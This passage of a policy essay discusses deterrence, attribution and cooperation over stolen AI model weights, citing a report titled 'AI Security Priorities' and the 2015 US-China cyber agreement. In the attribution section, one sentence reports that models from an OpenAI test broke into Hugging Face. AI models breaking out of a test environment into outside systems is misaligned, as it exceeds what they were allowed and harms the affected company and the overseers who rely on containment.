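The United States threatens other countries over nuclear material they might lose, but it would more often be the target of such threats over model weights, because American companies hold most of the strongest closed models. If terrorists used a stolen American model to attack Brazil or India, neither could credibly threaten force against the United States, and sanctions might hurt their own economies more than the American one. They could still fine the American company or shut it out of their markets. The EU's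 market is large enough to make that a serious threat, and fining a company is much less likely to start a conflict than threatening its government.

The United States and China can each do great harm in retaliation, so threats between them over careless custody of weights would be no more believable than the American threat to Russia over stolen uranium. Chinese developers also publish many of their best models, and a government can hardly threaten to punish the leak of a model that anyone can download.

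Threatening the thief is more plausible than threatening the custodian. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed, mostly secret plan for American officials and a short public warning that is deliberately less specific. A coherent plan would match the response to the act, so stealing weights would not automatically bring the same penalty as sabotaging a data centre. No American office is currently responsible for producing such a plan.

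A similar threat may have worked for a time. In September 2015, while the United States was reportedly preparing sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The precedent is also imperfect because a government that wants weights for its army could say the promise never covered them.

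According to *AI Security Priorities*, the United States usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. Attackers also plant false evidence. In 2018 malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that made it look North Korean, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. When models from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a government that had rushed to blame a foreign state would have been wrong.

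An accuser in a case of leaked weights has to identify the model, the custodian that lost it, the thief and the attacker. The last three may be different parties in different countries. If the accuser is 90 per cent sure of each identification, given that the earlier ones are right, it has only a 66 per cent chance of being right about all four (0.9⁴). That may be enough to justify asking another government for its records, but not serious retaliation.

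Cooperation on security requires much less certainty about who is responsible than punishment does. A company that learns how thieves broke into a competitor can fix the same weakness without knowing which government sent them. Governments can share warnings about intruders without agreeing on whom to punish. *AI Security Priorities* recommends trusted channels for sharing such warnings between companies and with governments. It argues that state-backed attackers coordinate their campaigns while defenders often work alone.

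Rivals would find it harder to cooperate on securing model weights than on securing Russian uranium. American specialists could help Russia guard its uranium partly because the United States had no wish to steal it. The United States and China may each want the other's weights, so neither is likely to show the other how it protects them. But both have an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminal gangs. They could promise to tell each other when such a group has stolen a model, and what the model can do, without revealing how the thieves got in.
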